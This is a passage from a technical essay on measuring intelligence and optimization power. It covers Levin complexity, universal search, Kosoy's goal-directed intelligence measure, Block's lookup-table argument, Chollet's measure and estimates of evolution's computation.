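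*Discrete choices*, such as Sarkar and colleagues' whole-number weights, have no gradient because there is nothing between one option and the next. Duchi and colleagues also mention simulations and auctions, where an agent sees the result of a decision but has no formula to differentiate.

*Local optima* trap any method that only moves downhill. Suppose each of 100 variables has two equally wide dips, one deeper than the other, and the score is the sum of the depths. There are 2¹⁰⁰ low points, and gradient descent from a random start has about one chance in 10³⁰ of ending in the best. An agent that knows the variables contribute separately needs only 101 queries to find the right combination of dips. It can switch one variable at a time to its other dip and check whether the score improves, as on the lock that shows how many bits are correct.

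In *chaotic* systems, the gradient exists but is almost useless. If a process doubles every small difference at each step, then after 50 steps a tiny difference in the starting value has grown by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The gradient equals that factor and predicts the effect only of changes smaller than about 10⁻¹⁵. Averaging the results of larger changes can still reveal a trend. Gradients in long recurrent computations can also have the opposite problem and shrink almost to zero.

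### The pace of natural selection

Natural selection has only black-box access. An organism's survival and reproduction act as its score, and no process traces an early death back to the genes responsible.

The simplest case is an asexual population in which half the offspring die before they can reproduce. Each survivor leaves two offspring on average, so selection can at most double a lineage's share of the population in each generation. After t generations, the chance that a random member carries a particular set of genes is at most 2^t times what it would be with mutation alone. Selection therefore adds at most one bit of optimization power per generation, and 332 bits would take at least 332 generations. In a population of a million, each bit takes at least a million lifetimes. The evolution strategy on the bowl needed three or four queries per bit.

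Sexual reproduction loosens this limit, because it can combine useful mutations from different lineages. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound on how much information selection can accumulate per generation. They measure information by how much selection changes a population compared with chance alone, which is close to the idea of optimization power. Selection needs the least variation in fitness to accumulate a bit when it acts weakly on each of many places in the genome, as it does for traits that depend on many genes with small effects. Selection also has to maintain the information it has accumulated, unlike the search in the bowl, where the best point so far stays where it is.

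### Similar networks at very different cost

Gradient descent and random sampling sometimes lead to nearly the same result. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of obtaining a neural network that classifies every training example correctly: training it with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and drawing all the weights at random repeatedly until a network fits. An earlier paper, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), had found promising signs that the two methods behave alike.

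In the main experiment, the networks learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits using 10,000 training images. Mingard and colleagues treated two networks as the same function if they gave the same answers on 100 test images, which allows 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, functions. They trained a million networks with SGD and approximated random sampling with a mathematical method that is exact for infinitely wide networks. Under both methods, the same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability. The average error on the test images was 1.88% with SGD and 1.61% with random sampling. Mingard and colleagues concluded that networks generalize well mainly because most weight settings that fit the data represent simple functions, and that the choice of optimizer has a smaller effect.

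Later experiments gave mixed results. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) note that the infinite-width approximation does not directly apply to practical networks. They also describe a 2024 study in which Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein drew weights at random until a network fitted the data. The resulting networks generalized worse than those trained with SGD, but the method could handle at most 32 training examples. Another study estimated the outcome of random sampling with larger datasets and found it as good as SGD or better in many cases.

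Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, and used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings give each level of test accuracy. For their basic network on handwritten digits, typical accuracy with 30 training examples was 28.5% under random sampling and 58.7% under gradient descent, a gap of 30.2 points. With 600 examples, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%, a gap of 13.5 points. The gap narrowed between 30 and 600 examples for every network and dataset they tested, although not always steadily.

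*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) proves that in matrix factorization, a simple stand-in for neural networks, random sampling generalizes worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper. So the close match that Mingard and colleagues found may hold only for some networks, and only with enough data.

Where it does hold, the two methods would get almost equal outcome-based scores, even though they require very different amounts of computation. Each added example makes a random draw less likely to fit the data, so the number of draws needed grows rapidly. Pakman and colleagues considered direct sampling infeasible for larger datasets, and even their indirect estimates took between 274 and 645 hours for most of the networks with 300 or 600 examples. With 10,000 examples, Mingard and colleagues could train a million networks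 by SGD but had to calculate what random sampling would have found.

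## Pricing computation against description length

A query count leaves out the computation an agent does without querying. In the black-box clique problem, 4,950 queries reveal the whole network, after which the agent has almost nothing left to ask but may still have an enormous amount to compute. An agent with white-box access starts in that position and can test candidates in its own memory, so it may need only one real try. To compare such agents, a measure of difficulty must also count computation.

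How much computation a problem requires is often unknown. The most famous question about this, *P versus NP*, is whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly (the class NP) is also one it can solve quickly (the class P). "Quickly" here means in polynomial time. Leonid Levin (2022) uses the example of coloring the nodes of a network with three colors so that linked nodes always differ, in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*. With 100 nodes, checking a coloring means looking at no more than 4,950 links, but there are 3¹⁰⁰ colorings, about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Every other problem in NP can be translated into this one, so a fast method for three-coloring would give a fast method for all of them.

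The question of whether P = NP dates from the early 1970s and was still open in early December 2026. Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

Guesses about difficulty can be badly wrong. Levin recalls that Andrei Kolmogorov challenged a seminar to prove what everyone believed, that multiplying two n-digit numbers requires about n² steps. Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a faster method, and later methods need a number of steps nearly proportional to n. The bound for the combination lock is safer because it counts queries. Even if P equaled NP, an agent that could only turn the dials would need half a million tries on average.

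### Levin complexity

Kolmogorov complexity charges for the length of a program and ignores its running time. *Levin complexity*, written Kt, charges for both:

$$Kt(w \mid x) = \min_{p} \{\, |p| + \log_2 T \;:\; \mathcal{U}(p,x) = w \text{ in } T \text{ steps} \,\}$$

Here x is the problem, w is a solution, and p is a program that produces w from x. The time T includes checking that w is correct. The string of a trillion zeros has a very short program, but the trillion steps needed to print it now add about 40 bits.

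Suppose a computer file opens with a random 20-bit password, and a program can test passwords on it. Leaving aside a few instructions and the time per test, there are several ways to open the file:

- A program that stores the password is 20 bits long and takes almost no time, so it costs 20.
- A program that tries every password stores none of it but runs about 2²⁰ tests. The logarithm of that is 20, so it also costs 20.
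- A program that stores the first ten bits and tries all 1,024 endings costs 10 + 10 = 20.

Each stored bit of a password adds one bit to the description length but halves the number of tests, which lowers the time term by one bit, so the total stays the same. A password with a pattern can have a lower total. For the string of ten million alternating bits, which scored 9,999,999 bits of optimization power, the total is only the length of a few instructions plus about 23 bits for the time to write it out.

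Levin complexity also defines the difficulty of a single problem. If we count only queries, any particular lock is trivial, because some method dials the right code first. Kt also counts the length of that method's program, which has to contain the code. Levin defines the hardness of a problem x as the lowest Kt(w|x) among its solutions w, and the solution that is easiest to find need not be the shortest. With this definition we can ask how hard it is to find a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, not just how hard theorems are in general.

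### Universal search

The exchange rate of one bit for one doubling of time comes from a search method that Levin published in 1973. *Universal search* tries all programs at once and gives more time to the shorter ones:

1. In phase i, take every program p of at most i bits.
2. Run each of them for 2^(i−|p|) steps, including the time to check its output.
3. If one of them produces a correct solution, stop. Otherwise begin phase i + 1.

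If the only programs of up to three bits are 0, 10, 110 and 111, they get 4, 2, 1 and 1 steps in phase 3, or 8 in total. Programs on the reference machine are *prefix-free*, meaning none is the beginning of another, so phase i never takes more than 2^i steps. A program that is |p| bits long and needs T steps finishes in phase k = |p| + log₂ T, rounded up. Phases 1 to k take fewer than 2^(k+1) steps in total. Levin complexity is therefore roughly the logarithm of the time that universal search needs.

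Storing the password seems to take much less computation than trying every possibility, but only to someone who already has it. Universal search has to try about a million programs to find the stored bits, which takes about as long as using one short program to test a million passwords.

*Towards Practical Universal Search* (Schaul and Schmidhuber, 2010) describes universal search as asymptotically the fastest method when nothing is known about a problem except a fast way to verify solutions. Asymptotic speed leaves out constant factors, and here the factor can be large. According to *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025), the universal solver takes at most 2^|A| times as long as the best solver A, where |A| is the length of A in bits. If P equals NP, universal search already solves three-coloring in polynomial time whenever a coloring exists. But if the best program is 1,000 bits long,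 the factor may be as large as 10³⁰¹.

Levin doubts the factor has to be so large. Human brains evolved for "jumping in trees", yet people prove theorems, so Levin suspects people have an efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. Each wasted bit in the reference machine's language doubles the search time, so that language would have to be extremely compact. Levin calls this view only a feeling, and the evidence for it is weak, since mathematicians start from centuries of other people's results. The formal version of the question, which remains open, is whether every algorithm for a problem like three-coloring can be made ten times faster on some infinite set of cases.

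The same prices can be turned into probabilities. The *Solomonoff prior*, a standard tool in the theory of prediction, gives each program a weight of 2^−|p|, so strings with short programs are more probable. A *speed prior* also reduces the weight of slow programs. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a version that divides the weight by the running time t:

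$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

The sum runs over all programs whose output begins with x. A program that stores the password and one that tries every password both get a weight of about 2⁻²⁰. Filan and colleagues show that Jürgen Schmidhuber's original speed prior of 2002 instead weights each program by 2^(−2|p|)/t, up to a constant factor, so each extra bit of length lowers the weight as much as two doublings of time. The program that stores the password then gets 2⁻⁴⁰, and the one that tries every password gets 2⁻²⁰. Both speed priors are computable, unlike the Solomonoff prior, but neither can be computed in polynomial time.

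### Task difficulty as search effort

Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, uses Levin's idea to define difficulty for tests that people, animals and machines can all take. The difficulty of a task is the logarithm of the number of steps it takes to find an acceptable policy by search and to verify it. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and it is acceptable if its average score reaches a threshold that the examiner sets. In symbols, slightly simplified,

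$$\hbar(\mu) = \min_{\pi}\,\big[\,L(\pi) + \log_2 S(\pi,\mu) + \log_2 B(\pi,\mu)\,\big]$$

where μ is the task, L is the length of policy π in bits, and S is the number of steps it takes per trial. B is the number of trials needed to confirm that the policy is acceptable, which matters when chance affects the results. Hernández-Orallo works through a policy of 10 bits that takes 200 steps, with a threshold of 0.5. If the policy always scores 1, four trials are enough and the difficulty is 19.6. If it always scores 0.51, the search needs 93 trials and the difficulty rises to 24.2. Finding the policy then takes about 23 times as many steps, only because it is harder to tell from one that fails.

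The threshold can also change which policy needs the fewest resources. In a task that researchers have given to dolphins and sea lions, the subject has to choose the panel with fewer dots. A program can do fairly well without counting by picking random points on both panels and choosing the panel where fewer of them land on a dot. It is right 74.6% of the time with 10 points per panel, 85% with 50, and 86.8% with 100. Many studies count 80% as success, so 50 points would be enough. If the examiner requires perfect accuracy, the search has to find a program that counts.

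This definition needs tasks with many different questions. If the only question is 1252/626, a program that prints "2" is acceptable, and the task is no harder than 6/3.

Hernández-Orallo distinguishes a task's difficulty from the resources an agent uses to perform it. The sizes and running times of possible policies determine the difficulty, but an examiner evaluating an agent needs to know only whether it takes the right actions "in due time".

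### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a measure of intelligence that itself takes computation into account. In an earlier post, *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, Kosoy had criticized the Legg-Hutter measure for placing no limit on the agent's computation, and called this the "efficiency problem". The later proposal starts from a different question, whether an observer who sees only an agent's policy can tell if the agent pursues a goal.

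Every policy is the best policy for some goal and some *prior*, meaning the agent's initial beliefs about its environment, so being optimal in this sense is not enough to make a policy goal-directed. A rock's behavior is optimal for the goal of doing exactly what the rock does, or under a prior in which any other behavior leads to disaster. Kosoy therefore penalizes complexity in the goal and the prior, measured in the same units as the policy's complexity.

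To price a policy, imagine a program that writes out a circuit, which then chooses the agent's actions one step at a time. Kosoy counts five resources:

- *Description*: the length of the program.
- *Computation time*: the size of the circuit.
- *Computation space*: the circuit's depth or the number of bits needed to record its state, whichever is larger.
- *Precomputation time*: how long the program takes to write the circuit.
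- *Precomputation space*: how much memory the program needs to do so.

The last two correspond roughly to the cost of training, which Kosoy prices separately from the cost of acting. The combined cost is

$$C = \ell + a\log t_{\text{run}} + b\,s_{\text{run}} + c\log t_{\text{pre}} + d\,s_{\text{pre}}$$

where ℓ is the description length, the t's are times and the s's are amounts of space. The numbers a, b, c and d form the *price vector*, and a bit of description always has a price of 1. Kosoy takes logarithms of the times for the same reason as Levin, so that a brute-force search over n bits costs about as much as storing n bits. The cost of a policy is that of the cheapest program and circuit that implement it.

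A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ such that every policy π′ with

$$\mathrm{E}_{\zeta\pi'}[U] \ge \mathrm{E}_{\zeta\pi}[U]$$

also satisfies

$$C(\pi') \ge D_{KL}(\zeta_0\|\zeta) + C(U) + g$$

Any policy that does at least as well must have a cost at least g greater than the combined cost of the goal and the prior. The cost of the prior ζ is the KL divergence between ζ and a reference prior ζ₀, which weights each environment by 2^−C.

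Suppose a game shows the agent a scrambled 20-bit password in each round and rewards it for recovering the original. The scrambling rule is public, and the password is new every time. Suppose also that computation time has a price of 1, the other three prices are zero, and the goal and the prior together cost 100, mostly for the scrambling rule. A policy that scrambles possible passwords one by one until a result matches has to contain the same rule and run it about a million times, so it costs about 120. If no cheaper policy wins as often, g is 20. If someone could unscramble a password about as fast as scramble it, a policy costing about 100 would be enough, and g would be close to zero.

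A high g therefore requires a goal that is much easier to state than to achieve. Kosoy notes one well-studied gap of this kind. Simulating an environment with hidden states takes polynomial time, but finding a nearly optimal policy for it is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

### Why the goal can't simply contain the policy

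Suppose someone tries to make a complicated but pointless policy look intelligent by choosing the goal "act exactly as this policy does". To state that goal, they must describe the policy, so C(U) is about as large as C(π). A short extra program can turn the goal back into the policy by choosing whichever action the goal rewards, so C(π) is at most slightly larger than C(U), and g is at most about zero.

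A commenter wondered whether the same trick works for every goal, in which case no policy could score high. Kosoy replied that it works only for contrived goals. In the password game, a program that knows the goal is to collect the payments still has to find out which of a million replies will be paid.

Contrived priors are harder to exclude. Under the usual definition of KL divergence, the formula as written gives an infinite penalty to any prior that completely rules out an environment in ζ₀. But a prior can put 99.9% of its weight on "disaster follows unless the agent obeys this policy", keep 0.1% on ζ₀, and incur a penalty of at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A long list of arbitrary actions could then score high. Reversing the order of the two distributions would make the penalty account for the policy the prior contains. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) avoids the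 problem by penalizing the description of the prior directly.

### Optimization power over policies

Kosoy remarks that if the goal and the prior are fixed, g is "essentially the same" as Yudkowsky's optimization power. The outcome is then a policy instead of a state of the world. The outcome set contains every policy with at least as much expected utility, and the baseline gives each policy a probability proportional to 2^−C:

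$$OP(\pi) \approx -\log_2 \sum_{\pi' \succeq \pi} 2^{-C(\pi')} \approx \min_{\pi' \succeq \pi} C(\pi')$$

The second step holds if the lowest-cost policies account for most of the sum. The minimum equals g plus the costs of the goal and the prior, which are constants here. In the password game, the optimization power is about 120 and g is 20.

The probability version sums over policies, so a thousand policies tied for the minimum would lower the optimization power by about ten bits without changing the minimum. For weights based on description length alone, Levin (2014), in *Occam Bound on Lowest Complexity of Elements*, proved that a set's total probability is close to that of its simplest member, unless the set contains a lot of information about which programs eventually halt. For example, if 1,024 of the roughly million 20-bit codes open a lock, their total probability under random dialing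 is 2⁻¹⁰. The smallest working code is typically around 1,000, so writing it down also takes about ten bits. Kosoy's later article still lists as an open problem whether the minimum and the probability version agree up to a constant for policies.

The earlier attempt to absorb difficulty failed because no single distribution over card orders could make sorting count as easy for every order an owner might name. This baseline avoids that problem. A policy that puts 34 cards into an arbitrary named order has to store 128 bits for the order, but the goal has to specify the same 128 bits, so Kosoy's subtraction cancels them and leaves only a modest amount for the sorting itself. A password that the agent already knows also cancels, because it appears in the prior as well as in the policy, so the dull person with the bank password gets almost no credit for it.

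The difficulty included in g is computational. For a real lock with a random code, counting upward from zero is as good as any other order. That policy is simple and takes very little computation, so g is close to zero even if opening the lock takes trillions of tries. The number of tries matters only if it delays or reduces the reward. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls such cases "password games" and suggests treating the password as pure chance, because only brute force could find it.

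The measure does not penalize an agent for its own cost. Once the goal and the prior are fixed, g depends on the agent only through its expected utility, which determines which policies count as doing at least as well. The formula then uses the lowest cost among these policies, not the agent's own. In the password game, an agent that needlessly repeats every test a thousand times has a cost of about 130, compared with 120 for an agent that doesn't repeat them, but both have a g of 20. They also score the same if the goal and the prior are allowed to vary, because they have the same policy. Slowness doesn't reduce the reward either, because the environment waits for the agent to act, as in the Legg-Hutter measure.

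The agent's own cost sets an upper limit on its score g, because any program that implements its policy π has a cost of at least C(π). A high g therefore requires a high cost, but a low g is compatible with any amount of waste. This means an outcome-set measure with a suitable baseline can reflect difficulty, but penalizing waste would require another term for the agent's actual cost.

### The unbounded version and open problems

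Kosoy first argued that the definition would be empty without a penalty for computation. The phrase "the best policy for U and ζ" specifies the best policy and is barely longer than the descriptions of U and ζ, so no policy could have a much greater description length than its goal and prior. Kosoy later corrected this argument. The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, even though it is a mixture of computable environments, so no program can follow that short instruction exactly. Kolmogorov complexity can therefore replace C, and g can still be large.

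The 2023 article develops this unbounded version as the *Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure* (ADAM). Changing the reference machine changes the score by at most a constant, whereas the Legg-Hutter ranking can change completely. Only an uncomputable policy can have an infinite score.

Leaving out computation has a drawback. Under ADAM, a policy's score cannot be much higher than its description length. A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* pointed out that explicit optimization algorithms are short, so some very capable agents may score low. One example is a few lines of code that examine every plan up to some enormous limit. A measure that also counted running time could take this long computation into account. Kosoy regards ADAM as tentative and expects to replace its complexity measure with one based on what the article calls "frugal" priors.

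Several questions about these measures remain open:

- *Intelligence by chance*: Kosoy conjectures that a random process rarely produces a policy with a high g unless the process is itself complex. Random bits easily produce long descriptions, but most of the resulting policies should serve no simple goal.
- *Possible scores*: It is unclear how closely spaced the possible values of g are, and how high a policy with a given number of internal states can score.
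- *Recovering the goal*: Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is perfectly optimal for two goals, the goals must be locally equivalent, differing only in zero and unit. The conjecture turned out to be false as stated, though Kosoy thinks that another version might be true.
- *Cost of measurement*: Kosoy also asks how much computation it takes to evaluate the bounded g for a policy whose program is known.

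## Lookup tables and costs paid in advance

Kosoy's measure and the Legg-Hutter measure depend only on an agent's policy, so two agents that would always act alike get the same score. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that converses as well as a person by looking up every reply in a list that people wrote beforehand. In Block's view, the machine has no intelligence at all.

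### Block's machine

The machine takes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Suppose the test lasts an hour. People can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite, and a large team of programmers could in principle list them all. The machine then works as follows:

1. The programmers select the conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, and record them on tape. They might choose the replies that one particular person would give, such as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha.
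2. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge answers with C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues in this way until the hour is over.

Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. "Intelligence" here means the ability to think at all, not the degree of that ability. Block compares the machine to Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves in the game against the other. The grandmasters are really playing each other, though Jones seems to be a genius.

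Block starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words and assumes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A list of all possible hour-long conversations, at 100 sentences each, would then have (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, entries. A more economical version of the machine stores a tree with a single reply to each remark. Only the judge's 50 sentences then multiply the possibilities, so the tree needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies. Even a conversation of five remarks and five replies would need about 10⁷⁵, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

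### Why a system of feasible size cannot be a table

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but argues that a short test can rule it out in practice:

1. English carries about one bit of information per character, or five per word. Each extra character therefore roughly doubles the number of things the judge might have said.
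2. The universe can store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits, by a deliberately generous estimate. This is about 2⁶⁶⁴, so a table runs out of room once the judge's remarks reach about 670 characters, or 140 words. Saying them takes less than a minute.
3. A system might pass one test by luck, so the judge holds k conversations, chosen at random. If the system can handle no more than half of all possible conversations, its chance of doing well in over three quarters of the k is less than e^(−k/16). That is about one in 500 for 100 conversations and one in 10²⁷ for 1,000.
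4. A system that passes can therefore almost certainly handle at least half of all possible conversations. A table for half of them wouldn't fit in the universe either, so the system must be doing something other than looking up replies.

The result hardly depends on the storage estimate. A stricter physical limit of about 10¹²⁰ bits reduces the 140 words to about 80, and a universe that could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits would raise them only to about 800. Shieber returned to the subject in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), which introduces a paper arguing that no memorizing machine can pass the Turing test.

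A system too small to store every answer has to work answers out. For example, a table of the products of all pairs of ten-digit numbers needs nearly 10²⁰ entries, but instructions for long multiplication fit on a page. A one-page program that always multiplies these numbers correctly must therefore contain a method. Several philosophers and computer scientists have similarly argued that, to explain how a compact, fast program could talk like a person, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason.

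On this view, how fast a system's resources grow with the length of the conversation is evidence of how it works. The table also shows that some program could pass a test of any fixed length. Skeptics who think that computers can never pass must therefore argue that every such program would be too large, too slow or too hard to find, which nobody knows how to prove.

### Objections to the resource argument

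Block had anticipated such a reply and answered that physical limits are irrelevant. If intelligence is defined as the capacity to respond sensibly, a conceivable machine that has this capacity but isn't intelligent refutes the definition, even if no one could build it. Block added that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, in which case the tapes could fit inside a head. Shieber replied that, according to current physics, the limit on stored information holds however finely matter is divided.

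Block also argued that anyone who sets a limit on storage or search concedes his main point, because intelligence then depends on how a system produces its behavior. He is right, and his argument supports including cost in a measure of intelligence. But a strict limit might exclude human thinking, which may also need resources that grow exponentially with the length of a task and succeed only because the tasks are short enough.

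Modest size doesn't prove intelligence either. Block imagines a computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the paths of all the particles in their body. It could run for a decade on the same equipment, but Block doubts that it would be thinking. Shieber claims only that Block's argument against the Turing test fails, and leaves open that another might succeed. *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's conclusion for a different reason, arguing that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

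Legg and Hutter do not care how an agent works inside. If it performs well in a wide range of environments, they write, "that is all that matters". Their formula could not distinguish agents by their inner workings anyway, because Block's table is itself a rule for responding to every possible history. They also point out that Block's objection applies to any test of external behavior, including most intelligence tests, and mention David Dowe's proposal to also require a compressed representation of the subject. Their position is consistent if the question is what an agent can achieve, but it doesn't help decide who deserves credit when someone else did the work beforehand.

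### Separate accounts for maker and machine

A compact program that converses well may exist, but finding it may take an astronomically long search. Once found, the program may take little computation to run. Counting its operations during a test would leave out the search, just as counting lookups leaves out the work of writing Block's table. Kosoy's formula includes a term for such precomputation, but most measures do not.

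Yudkowsky warns against confusing an optimizer with whatever built it. Deep Blue's programmers were not superhuman chess players, so the program's strength at chess does not measure theirs. Similarly, humans can be efficient even though evolution, which produced them, is extremely wasteful. Natural selection favors genes that leave more copies, but people mostly want other things.

This suggests assessing each optimizer separately. We credit Deep Blue with its moves and count against it the work of examining hundreds of millions of them a second. We credit the programmers with the program and count against them the work of designing it. The rule works well here because choosing a move and writing a program are different achievements. In Block's case, the programmers and the machine produce the same sensible replies. If we credit the programmers with those replies, we can credit the machine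 only with finding the right place on a tape.

Yudkowsky also suggested measuring how much prior optimization it would take to get the same result with equal or fewer resources. The six-digit lock is a simple example, with preparation measured in bits. To match an agent that reliably opens the lock within ten tries, a blind guesser would have to know five of the digits beforehand, which is log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits. Matching an agent that needs up to a million tries takes no preparation. This quantity is a kind of difficulty, because it depends on the least preparation that would be enough, not on how much the agent's makers actually did.

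### Chollet's charge for information

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, charges for preparation by the information it provides. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that skill alone is a poor measure because developers can "buy" as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, relative to its priors, its experience and the tasks' generalization difficulty. In slightly simplified notation,

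$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} \Pr(C)\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

The average runs over the tasks T. θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω is the value the examiner places on solving it. C is a *curriculum*, the sequence of situations and feedback the learner receives in training. The sum includes only curricula that lead to the required skill, so a learner that sometimes fails gets a lower score.

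The other three terms use Kolmogorov complexity. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task, and let K(S | A) be the number of bits still needed to write S for someone who already has A:

- *Priors*, P, are the share of S that the learner has before training. If S is 100 bits long and the untrained learner leaves 80 of them to be specified, P is 0.2. Built-in knowledge that has nothing to do with the task is almost free.
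- *Experience*, E, is the relevant new information the learner receives in training, also divided by the length of S. Noise is free, and so is repetition of things the learner already knows.
- *Generalization difficulty*, GD, is the share of S still missing for someone who has both the untrained learner and the shortest program that does perfectly in training. It is a credit, not a charge. If the simplest way to succeed in training also succeeds in the test, GD is zero.

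In symbols, with A₀ for the untrained learner, Aₜ for the learner at step t, dₜ for the data it receives then, and R for the shortest perfect program in training:

$$P = \frac{K(S)-K(S\,|\,A_0)}{K(S)}, \qquad GD = \frac{K(S\,|\,R,A_0)}{K(S)}$$

$$E = \frac{1}{K(S)}\sum_t \big[K(S\,|\,A_t)-K(S\,|\,A_t,d_t)\big]$$

The experience term, E, in Chollet's formula penalizes slow learners. Suppose a lesson contains 40 of the 80 bits that a learner lacks, and GD is 0.5. A learner that absorbs the whole lesson at once has an E of 0.4, so its fraction is 0.5/(0.2 + 0.4), or 0.83. Another learner absorbs only half of what is still new to it each time it sees the lesson. It receives 40 new bits, then 20, then 10 and so on, for a total of almost 80. Its E is therefore almost 0.8, and its fraction falls to about 0.5.

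Priors lower the score by increasing the denominator and by limiting GD, because whatever the learner knew at the start can't be missing later. A learner that starts with 90 of the 100 bits has a GD of at most 0.1, so its fraction is at most 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A system that can do the task before training, such as Block's machine or Deep Blue, scores close to zero however well it performs. Chollet distinguishes the process of intelligence from the artifact it produces, and for a chess program that process took place in the programmers.

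None of these terms depends on how much computation a learner uses. Suppose one learner finds its solution by testing all programs of up to 100 bits, more than 10³⁰ of them, and another finds the same solution from the same data in a second. If they started with the same priors, they get the same score.

Chollet left out computation because information efficiency seemed the most useful thing for AI research to measure at the time. He suggested that others could add other factors where they matter, such as the computation used in training or by the finished program, the time before the program is ready, energy, and the risk of gathering experience. He noted that information efficiency is often a proxy for energy and risk. The ARC puzzles, which Chollet introduced in the same paper, follow the definition by giving only a few examples of each task.

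The number of bits counted for prior information can also differ greatly from the resources used to obtain it. A burglar who knows five digits of the lock's code has 16.6 bits of prior information, whether the owner mentioned the digits or the burglar spent a year discovering them.

### What evolution spent

Human beings are the extreme case of optimization done in advance. The human genome has about three billion letters, so it holds at most about six billion bits. That is less than many computer programs, but the evolutionary search that produced the genome was vastly larger.

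Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how fast a computer would have to be to repeat the evolution of nervous systems in one year:

1. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, that makes 10²⁴, and other animals might raise the total to 10²⁵. Shulman and Bostrom chose high figures on purpose.
2. Nervous systems appeared less than a billion years ago. To fit a billion years into one, the simulation must run a billion times faster than life.
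3. Simulating a neuron in real time takes about 1,000 operations a second with a very simple model and 1.2 million with a realistic one. The most detailed models need up to 10,000 times more than the realistic one, while models that treat groups of neurons as units need 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple one.

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations a second, but these assumptions give a low end of 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 1, or 10³⁴. Over the full year, the corrected range comes to between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. Even at the published low figure, a supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would need ten trillion years to finish.

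The estimate covers only nervous systems and omits the bodies and surroundings that a simulation might also need. On the other hand, evolution was not a search for intelligence. Much of the selection was for other traits, such as defenses against parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could avoid such waste, but they cannot tell whether this would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The estimated range describes how much computation evolution used, and producing intelligence may take far less.

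It could also be higher, because Earth may have been lucky. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, every civilization would find that it had evolved on its own planet. Earth would then resemble the agent that opened the lock on the tenth try, having used far less computation than a success takes on average. Some forecasters have since used the computation of evolution as an upper limit on the computation needed to create human-level AI, mostly without allowing for this possibility.

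These figures suggest that Block's machine would score low on Yudkowsky's alternative measure, despite all the work that went into writing its table, because it uses so many resources. The machine needs storage for about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies. Someone with a comparable amount of computation could simulate evolution many times over and obtain a good conversationalist with little prior design.

### Spreading the cost over many uses

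One way to charge for earlier work is to divide it among the occasions on which it is useful. If a one-time search costs F and each use afterwards costs c, then n uses cost F/n + c each. A method without preparation that costs b per use is cheaper at first, and the two break even when

$$n = \frac{F}{b-c}$$

Suppose a model trained by reinforcement learning gives answers as good as those from best-of-1,000 sampling, but generates only one per question instead of a thousand. Suppose its training takes as much computation as generating ten million answers, a figure invented for this example. The trained model generates 999 fewer answers per question, so the two methods will have used the same total computation after 10,000,000/999, or about 10,010, questions.

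| Questions answered | Trained model, cost per question | Best-of-1,000, cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,001 | 1,000 |
| 10,010 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 11 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.01 | 1,000 |

The trained model has used a hundred times as much computation as the sampler after a hundred questions, but only about a ninetieth as much after a million. The model is the same in both cases, so a score based on its average computation per question would depend partly on how many questions people ask it. An examiner testing a new model would have to guess that number.

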